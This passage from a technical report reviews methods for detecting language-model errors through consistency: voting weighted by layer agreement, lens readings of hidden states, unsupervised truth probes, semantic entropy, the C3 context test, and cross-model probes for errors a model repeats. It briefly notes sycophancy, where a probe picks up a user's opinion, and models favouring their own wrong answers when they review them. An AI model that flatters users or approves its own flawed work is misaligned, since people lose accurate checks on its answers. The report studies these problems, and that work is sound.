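Weighting votes by these scores can overturn a majority. Suppose three paths answer India with scores of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, and two answer China with scores of 0.77 and 0.81. India wins a plain vote by three to two, but China wins the weighted vote by 1.58 to 1.35. If the wrong paths had the higher scores, weighting could replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

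In practice, the weighting can only change the outcome of close votes. To overturn a majority of three to two, the minority's average score has to be more than 1.5 times the majority's. In the problem about Polly, the highest score was only 1.33 times the lowest. At that ratio, with 40 paths, the weighting could overturn a majority of at most 22 to 18, even if every minority path had the highest score and every majority path had the lowest.

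The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets under chain-of-thought prompting. Xie and colleagues adjusted the predictions so that half were true and half false.

| Model | One greedy answer | Plain vote | Vote weighted by internal consistency | Same, with learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
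| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8% to 4.9%. Those figures match the gap between the weighted vote and a single greedy answer, so they include the gain from voting itself. Compared with a plain vote, the weighting added 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points here, and 0.1 to 1.2 points when the models first split each problem into simpler questions.

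Xie and colleagues also weighted votes by the gap between the two most probable answer tokens in the final layer, which worked almost as well as internal consistency. This method doesn't require reading inner layers. Internal consistency was 0.2 to 1.2 points better under chain-of-thought prompting, but the final-layer gap was slightly better for three of the four models when they split the problems up. Giving each layer its own weight, learned from 500 held-out questions per dataset, helped more. Weights learned on PrOntoQA alone worked nearly as well on the other datasets, which suggests that the same layers are informative across these tasks.

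A newer study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), tested seven ways of weighting votes by a model's confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi didn't test the layer score, which could still do better, but it would also have few close votes to change.

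It is also unclear how much information the inner layers add to the final one. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens to measure uncertainty at each layer. Uncertainty began to differ between right and wrong answers several layers before the end, but the difference was clearest at the final layer.

### Lenses that correct for the differences between layers

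The logit lens presupposes that every layer stores information in the format the top layer uses. Belrose and colleagues replaced this with a weaker assumption in their *tuned lens*, which first translates each layer's state:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ a list of numbers. Training sets them for each layer so that the reading is as close as possible to the model's final output. Training requires ordinary text but no correct answers, and it does not change the model itself. The method assumes that a linear translation is enough and that the training text resembles the questions the tester will ask.

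On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some words over others so strongly that its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the average predictions of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, so a tester may not need to train a new lens for every version of a model.

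A tuned lens is trained to bring each layer's reading closer to the model's final output, and internal consistency is measured by comparing those readings with that same output. A tuned lens will therefore probably give higher consistency scores than the logit lens on the same model, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

The main refinement of 2026 is the *Jacobian lens*, which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It asks how a small change to a hidden state would, on average, change the final layer. The answer for each layer is a matrix J_ℓ, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions in the text. The lens then reads the state as

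softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where "norm" is the rescaling in step 2, W_U is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows what the model is disposed to say at some point, not necessarily next. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the model just counted. But the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the inner layers, and the next number appeared only in the last few layers. A mismatch between the lens reading and the output therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the inner layers favoured a different answer. A tester who wants a consistency score should compare only the candidate answers and expect some harmless mismatches like this.

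Roughly the first third of the layers remained noisy even with the Jacobian lens. *U-Space* describes another variant, the R-Lens, which limits the errors that build up when the calculation runs back through many layers and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

### Probes and unsupervised truth directions

Researchers train a truth probe on questions with known answers, then compare its predictions with the model's output. This assumes that the labels are reliable and that the probe has learned to detect truth rather than some quirk of its training questions. *DECK* (2026) found that a correctness probe worked at all four tested layers on the dataset it was trained on but mostly failed on another. This problem matters more when probes are used to detect errors.

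Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and removed the average difference between the two sets of hidden states. They then searched for a direction in the hidden states, a weighted sum of their numbers, that would give each version a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the one for "No", the search minimises the sum of two penalties:

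consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

If a direction gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A direction that gives both versions 0.5 has no consistency penalty but a confidence penalty of 0.25, so the search avoids it.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the truth direction's accuracy stayed above 82%. However, the penalties don't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the ends leaves the penalties unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher on the test questions, so this step required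 labels.

The method assumes that few features other than truth keep both penalties low. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can reduce both to zero. A classifier does this by giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the feature, and the reverse to the rest. They tested this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and in many runs the classifier sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word.

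In another version, the prompt included Alice's opinion of the film, and the method recovered her opinion instead of the review's. This is a serious fault for studying sycophancy, because a user cue is the same kind of statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature must be knowledge. A tester can repeat the Banana test before trusting a direction found this way.

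### The spread of hidden states across samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, looked inside the model but compared samples instead of layers. They drew ten answers per question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. Their score, EigenScore, is high when these ten states point in different directions. With K answers,

EigenScore = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

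where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix, after a small constant of 0.001 has gone onto its diagonal. Eigenvalues describe how much the states vary along separate directions. For two answers whose states have length 1 and a similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011, and the score is −1.91. At a similarity of 0.5 they are 1.501 and 0.501, and the score rises to −0.14.

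In this report's terms, that is resampling consistency measured on hidden states. It doesn't require grouping answers by meaning, but it assumes that answers with the same meaning have similar hidden states. It still needs ten runs, and it doesn't flag a wrong answer that is repeated in all ten.

On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, two sets of questions about supplied passages. Measuring how much the answers' wording overlapped gave 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, EigenScore reached 0.83 and a simple average of token probabilities 0.84. EigenScore's advantage thus seems to be on longer answers, where wording varies more. The main comparison left out semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, so it doesn't show whether using hidden states works better than that. Hidden states from the middle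 layers worked clearly better than those from the first or last ones.

### How little the hourglass experiment can show

If the hourglass pattern that Liang and colleagues describe is real, testers could use it to predict where in a model to expect agreement. Their experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct can't establish that it is. They took six latent readings, from two attention heads in each of three layers, and the model has more than a thousand heads. The two heads disagreed only in the middle layer, but the pattern requires disagreement in the lowest layer.

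Liang and colleagues turned on chain-of-thought prompting for the five written responses to make them more diverse. The wider spread at the response end of the hourglass may therefore come from the prompting, and not from a difference between choosing a token and writing a full response. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model's own words disturb a judgement it had already formed, which is plausible and resembles what Xie and colleagues found under chain-of-thought prompting. Testing this would require hundreds of questions, the same prompt at every level, and readings from many more attention heads.

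### Biased layers, noisy layers and long answers

Some layers favour one word whatever the question. In Llama-2-7B, the next-to-last layer gave "True" a probability of over 90% on every PrOntoQA problem. If six of 31 layers behave like this, they add 0.19 to the score of every "True" answer and nothing to the score of a "False" answer.

Xie and colleagues corrected for this separately at each layer. They computed the probability of "True" relative to "False" for every question in the dataset, found the median, and counted only questions at or above it as "True". If a layer gives four questions 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88, the median is 0.92, so the first two count as "True" and the others as "False". The correction can't be applied to a single answer without a reference set of questions. It also assumes that half the answers are true. In a set where 80% are, at least 30% of the readings would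 be wrong.

Early layers add noise to these measurements. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens mostly gave rare words there, probably because it couldn't decode those layers and most of the vocabulary is rare. The tuned lens gave very frequent words instead, which look like the model's first guesses. Neither kind of word is much evidence of the model's answer to a particular question. Leaving out the early layers helps, but a tester who tries several ranges of layers and keeps the best will overstate the result. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that yield to a majority, fixed its range in advance and excluded the last layer, which is the output.

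Answers longer than one token cause trouble because a lens reads one token at a time. "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with "New", so layers that favour different cities would count as agreeing. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using only "True" and "False". More recent work has found several ways round it:

- *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each main word in a name and takes the best-ranked one. It counts a hit if that token is among the top 100, then subtracts the hit rate for an unrelated name.
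- *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) scores the whole answer at each layer, with and without the question in front of it, and adds up how much the question raised the answer's probability.
- *Listen to the Layers* (2026) averages the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and measures how far the averages differ between middle layers. This shows how much the state changes, but not which answer a layer favours.
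- *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model whether it can answer the question and combines the probability of "Yes" over layers and tokens, so the length of the eventual answer doesn't matter.

Companies don't normally release the hidden states of closed models. Anthropic's researchers could read Sonnet 4.5's hidden states because Anthropic made the model. Outside testers have to work with open models and can't assume that the results carry over to the strongest closed models. Ready-made Jacobian lenses are available for some open models.

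### Information that is readable but not used

Even a clean reading shows only that a hidden state contains some information, not that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Xie and colleagues gave a similar reason for moving from probes to the logit lens: a probe's accuracy shows what information someone can extract, not how the model produces its answer. But the logit lens has the same weakness, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it "fundamentally correlational rather than causal".

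To test whether a model uses the information a lens decodes, researchers have to change the hidden state and check how the output changes. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden states that most affected the tuned lens's output and removed them from the running model. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the part of the hidden states that the Jacobian lens decodes. The model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning, which suggests that it uses this information for some tasks but can do others without it.

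The same approach works for a single answer. In the rice example, a tester could swap the strengths of the "China" and "India" directions at layer 20 and let the remaining layers run. If the output changes to India, the model was using what the lens read there. If it stays China, the result is less clear, because the model may not have used that reading or may have recovered the answer from information stored elsewhere.

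## Detecting hallucination from unstable answers

Anyone can look for signs of hallucination without access to a model's hidden states by asking it the same question more than once. If the answers disagree, the model may be making them up.

### Why guesses tend to disagree

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", its training data doesn't strongly favor any profession, so it spreads the probability over many, and repeated sampling will give different ones.

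The argument depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and divides the rest evenly among k wrong answers. Two samples then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/k

If a model gives the correct answer, "China", 80% of the time and "India" 20% of the time, two sampled answers match 68% of the time. If it is right only 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine other countries, agreement falls to 10%, and the detector correctly flags the model as unreliable. But if it is right 10% of the time and answers "India" the other 90%, agreement rises to 82%, and the detector rates it as more reliable than the model that is right 80% of the time.

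The method assumes that wrong answers vary from sample to sample while right ones repeat, so Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even when one model's samples agree, different models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. A second model may therefore help detect some of the errors that the first one repeats.

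Starting a fresh conversation for each sample doesn't always keep the samples independent. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026) reports that answers from separate sessions were artificially alike at first because the chat assistants' memory feature was on.

### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Manakul and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3. They had it write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found false information in about 73% of them. For each passage, they sampled 20 more at temperature 1 and checked every sentence of the original against the new samples.

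They compared five ways to do the check, from simple word statistics to asking a language model whether a sampled passage supports the sentence. In the last method, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all the passages. A sentence that gets "no" for 15 of the 20 passages and "yes" for the other 5 scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score 73.0, because 73.0% of the sentences were false. Detecting them with GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2. They report that SelfCheckGPT did considerably better than methods based on token probabilities, although it uses only text.

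One weakness is that a passage can fail to support a sentence just because it doesn't mention the subject, so a true detail that GPT-3 included only occasionally would look like an invention. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when they resampled biographies: one version of a sentence described the person's family and another the person's profession. They therefore split the text into single claims, had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They tested this method on 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people; 45 of the claims were false. The method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the remaining mistakes came from poorly aimed questions.

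Their main experiment used shorter answers. They gave 400 questions from each of five datasets to six 2023 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of these questions come with background passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, for example, Llama 2 linked it to cell growth in one answer, to the cell's skeleton in another and to the metabolism of fats in a third. Semantic entropy was high, and the model's main answer was wrong.

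Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the last hidden state | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning added about 0.1 to the AUROC. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

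Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors are a main kind of error. They reason that the trained classifier did worse even though it can also detect other kinds. That isn't very strong evidence, because a simple classifier trained on a few hundred examples may just be a weak detector. The results do show that many of the 2023 models' errors varied from sample to sample. Asking the model whether its answer was true seemed to work better in larger models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

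### C3: adding a neutral sentence

Repeating the same prompt may not vary a model's answers enough to reveal that it is guessing. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, therefore put a different sentence before the question each time, one that is on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" They call their measure Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3.

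The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to the original question at temperature 1.
2. Have a language model write neutral sentences, and drop those too similar to one already chosen.
3. Sample 30 answers with these sentences in front of the question.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the sentences. To check that the sentences were neutral, they compared the number of correct answers with and without them on one benchmark and found no systematic rise or fall. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every sentence was harmless.

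They tested 26 models, but only 16 of them on all six benchmarks. The other ten, including GPT-5, answered only high-school statistics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the average AUROC over the 16 models. They counted a question as answered correctly if the model got it right in at least half of its samples.

| Benchmark | C3 | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-reported confidence |
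|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

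The models' own confidence ratings were almost useless for finding errors. They typically reported confidence close to 100%, even on SimpleQA, where most of the models were usually wrong.

C3's lead over resampling is modest and varies by model. On SimpleQA, resampling did better for five of the 16 models and tied for one. C3's largest gain was on Llama-3.2-1B, where AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.942. That tiny model seems to get almost none of these questions right, so its AUROC depends on very few correct answers. C3 also uses 60 answers per question. If the resampling score used only 30, some of the difference may come from the extra answers, although Wu and colleagues found that results settled after about 20.

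The paraphrasing figures need checking before anyone relies on them. On SVAMP, all 16 models have an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower for paraphrasing than for resampling, and a calibration error exactly 0.015 higher. Separate measurements are very unlikely to produce the same gaps for all 16 models. On SimpleQA, each model's four paraphrasing scores also differ from its resampling scores by nearly the same amount.

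There is also a problem with the formula. For answers that either match or don't, it is

C3 = 1 − ½(a + b − 2c)

where a is the share of agreeing pairs among the original answers, b the share among the answers given after a neutral sentence, and c the share of agreeing pairs with one answer from each set. If all 30 answers change from China to India, a and b are 1, c is 0, and C3 is 0. If all 60 are China, C3 is 1. But C3 is also 1 if all 60 answers are different, because a, b and c are then all 0. A model that guesses wildly would get a perfect score.

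This is hard to reconcile with C3's good results on SimpleQA. Resampling also did well there, so many wrong answers must have varied. A simpler variant that uses only c doesn't have this fault, and it reached 0.813 on SimpleQA, against 0.823 for the full formula. It seems the safer choice for repeating the test.

A small, inexpensive model can write the neutral sentences. C3 reached 0.833 on SimpleQA with sentences from the open model Qwen3-8B, and 0.801 with random snippets of web text. On-topic sentences therefore seem to help a little, but most of the signal remains without them.

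### Where the link is strong and where it is weak

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, set out to test the assumption itself. They stated it in three ways:

- **Sim-Correct:** a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
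- **Sim-Any:** a right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

They sampled 30 outputs per item on eight datasets covering question answering, news summarisation and translating questions into SQL database queries. On average, all three statements held on every dataset. Sim-Correct showed the largest difference, but only Sim-Any is useful to someone who doesn't already know which answers are right.

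Xiao and colleagues therefore built a detector on Sim-Any, which scores each answer by its average similarity to the others. Its AUROC was 0.85 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on Spider, a set of SQL tasks. Token probabilities gave AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Granite 13B answered the questions and CodeLlama 34B wrote the SQL, and both models were already old.

Two features of the design may make the results look better than they are. Xiao and colleagues sampled answers at six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5, and a high temperature can make an answer both more unusual and more likely to be wrong. In question answering, they also used word overlap both to compare answers with each other and to grade them against the reference, so a long-winded correct answer could count as both unusual and wrong. The SQL result avoids the second problem because they graded each query by running it on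 the database.

The link was weaker for a model fine-tuned on SQL tasks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make wrong queries more alike, which would undermine the assumption that errors differ from one another.

Typical answers are more often right than unusual ones, but how often they are right depends on the model and the task. These findings therefore support a more limited claim than Liang and colleagues' hypothesis that consistency is "(almost) correctness". On Spider, only 21% of the queries were right. Rejecting the least typical ones raised the accuracy of the rest to 35%, averaged over all possible cut-offs, so even fairly typical queries were often wrong. On CoQA, the same procedure raised accuracy from 62% to 83%.

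*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) goes to the other extreme and calls most current methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality" because they only measure agreement among outputs. These methods never check facts, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 does help tell correct answers from wrong ones, as long as the model's errors vary across samples.

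In Wu and colleagues' table, consistency worked best on open-ended tasks, where there are many ways to be wrong and two guesses rarely coincide. On a question with four options, two random guesses agree a quarter of the time, and most guesses can land on the same tempting wrong option. They also found a cluster of MMLU statistics questions that models answered consistently but wrongly, which they attribute to shared misconceptions. The MMLU average also hides large differences between models, since C3 reached at least 0.75 for GPT-4.1, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

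*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports a small test of four newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. In each of two runs, the author asked every model five times for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues, with web search on. The stability of the five answers was closely related to their average accuracy (R² = 0.94 over 64 sets of answers). Self-reported confidence was not closely related to accuracy, and in one case Gemini reported 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% off.

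Part of that correlation is built in, because a single answer that is far off lowers both the stability and the average accuracy of its set. The five sets farthest from the trend are more informative. All concerned little-known leagues, and four were more consistent than accurate. In some of them, the model repeatedly guessed too high a number of games. The author suggests first asking an easy question on the same topic with web search off, such as the score in that league's final, and not relying on the model for that topic if it can't answer.

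### Setting a threshold

To use a consistency score to reject answers, a tester must choose a cut-off. This requires a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those the model will be asked in use. The tester scores the model's answers for consistency, tries several cut-offs, and counts the errors each one catches and the correct answers it flags. The tester then checks whether the chosen cut-off still works on a second set of questions.

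Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and we sample ten answers to each question. The figures below are invented, but they correspond to an AUROC of 0.79, about the average for semantic entropy.

| Flag the answer if | Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Correct answers flagged (of 800) | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 6 samples agree | 80 | 40 | 86.4% |
| fewer than 8 agree | 130 | 120 | 90.7% |
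| fewer than 10 agree | 164 | 320 | 93.0% |

Moving from the second rule to the third catches 34 more errors but flags 200 more correct answers. Even the strictest rule misses 36 errors. The extra flags could be worthwhile if each one only triggers a quick web search, but if a doctor has to review every flagged answer, the second rule is probably better.

The second rule's flags become less reliable as the model improves. If the model gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right and the detection rates stay the same, the rule flags about 33 wrong answers and 143 correct ones, so more than four in five flags are false alarms.

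A cut-off chosen on a small test set is unreliable. With only 50 known errors, a measured detection rate of 65% means the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 78%. The best cut-off also depends on the temperature, the number of samples and the way of grouping answers, so the tester should set it again after changing any of these.

Requiring complete agreement becomes stricter with every added sample. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 each time, at least one sample will be wrong, and the rule will flag the answer, in about 14% of cases with three samples and 40% with ten. A cut-off based on the share of agreeing answers avoids much of this effect.

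Difficult paraphrases add to the false alarms, and the stress test by Yu and colleagues shows a bad case. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 answered at least one of five paraphrases wrongly for 17.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 65.4%. A rule that flags an answer whenever one paraphrase changes it would reject all of these correct answers.

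### The cost in extra computation

For short answers, semantic entropy takes ten extra samples per question, plus the comparisons needed to group them. C3 takes 60 answers and up to 30 neutral sentences per question. The sentences take less compute than the answers. Qwen3-8B generated 6,000 of them, enough for 200 questions, in 32 minutes on a single GPU.

Checking long texts takes much more computation. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT study had eight sentences on average, so using a language model to check one passage against 20 samples takes 160 calls, in addition to generating the samples. Farquhar and colleagues' method needs 18 new answers for each claim, or nearly 130 for a biography with about seven claims, not counting the calls to extract the claims, write the questions and compare the answers. Checking only the claims that matter, such as the dose in a medical answer, would reduce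 the computation roughly in proportion to the number of claims skipped.

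## Wrong answers that a model repeats consistently

Drawing more samples can't reveal a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues classify a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent if 15 more samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all match its meaning, and as unstable otherwise.

The low temperature makes this condition easier to meet. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, it would give the first answer in all 15 samples about 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the model would give it in all 15 samples about 83% of the time.

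### How common these errors are

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine open models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. These may not be the same self-consistent errors the smaller models made. A larger model may correct some of those and repeat a single wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied.

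Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, used a looser definition, which counts an error if the model's samples agree more than they do for the average correct answer. On TriviaQA, such errors made up 20% of all errors for Llama-3.1-8B and 53% for Llama-3.3-70B. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 32% at 7 billion parameters to 42% at 72 billion. As a share of all answers, however, they rose from 5.8% to 9.2% in the Llama models and fell from 12.8% to 10.4% in the Qwen models, so scaling up doesn't consistently reduce or increase them.

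### How well detectors find them

For each model, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was unstable. The two sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of correct ones. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ were:

| Detector | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
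| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors. It is lowest when all samples agree, as they did for every error in the test set, so no correct answer could score lower than an error. If 92% of the correct answers were equally stable and the rest varied, the AUROC would be 0.92/2, or 0.46. The drop for the probes is more informative, because self-consistent errors aren't defined by hidden states. It suggests that the model's hidden states for these errors also resemble those for correct answers more than other errors' do.

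Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 80 of them self-consistent. A test that looks for disagreement can catch at most 120, or 60%. With the semantic entropy figures above, its overall AUROC would be 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.71. If a better model makes half as many inconsistent errors but still makes 80 self-consistent ones, the test can catch at most 60 of 140, or 43%, and its AUROC falls to 0.64, even though neither kind of error has become harder to detect.

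### Letting the model check its own work

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even when they reviewed it in a fresh conversation. Each model judged the same collection of wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. The difference remained after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was to all the judges.

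*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* examines whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it writes and when it reviews. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to solve the new question. In another, it gives an example with a list of attributes and then judges whether the example has them all. The study ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and corrected the scores for chance:

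adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Agreement of 80% on a yes-or-no check, where chance is 50%, therefore counts as 0.6.

The study then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of them. An increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, after adjusting for accuracy on ordinary medical questions.

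The comparison is observational and covers only ten models, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more prone to mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so a hospital can't use the score to identify which topics to worry about. Much of the link between consistency and mistakes also came from one test, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. A model that accepts incomplete explanations may also leave out safety warnings, a common mistake in the clinical triage cases. And a model that tends to say yes will approve its own work whether or not it applies concepts consistently.

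### Consulting a second model

Different models often repeat errors on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. At that rate, a second model would share about 8 of the 80 self-consistent errors in the example above and might help expose the other 72.

Tan and colleagues built a *cross-model probe* on this idea. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe turns its hidden state into an error score. They then combine this with the score from a probe on the first model:

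score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The combined score is a weighted average of the two scores, with the weight λ chosen on held-out questions. For example, if the scores are 0.3 and 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. The second model only has to read one answer, so this takes much less compute than sampling many answers from both models.

With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on another dataset, and from 0.79 to 0.87 when they were trained on SciQ. The method improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested, but it needs labelled answers to train the probes and access to both models' hidden states.

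Part of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from its being a different model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the smaller Llama-3.2-3B raised this only to 0.845. Adding Qwen2.5-72B instead raised it to 0.869, but the best λ was then 1, which ignores the first model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the same problem. It tested how well models found 150 errors planted in code and documents originally written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may simply reflect GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer.

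The overlap may be higher than 9.6% for other pairs of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

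These two figures are compatible because the 60% excludes questions that one model got right. For example, if Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on a quarter of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 40% of that quarter, the overlap would be 10%.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often a whole panel makes the same error. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved every problem once. If s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer, then for a panel of M models

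chance of a unanimous error = sᴹ × chance that all M models are wrong

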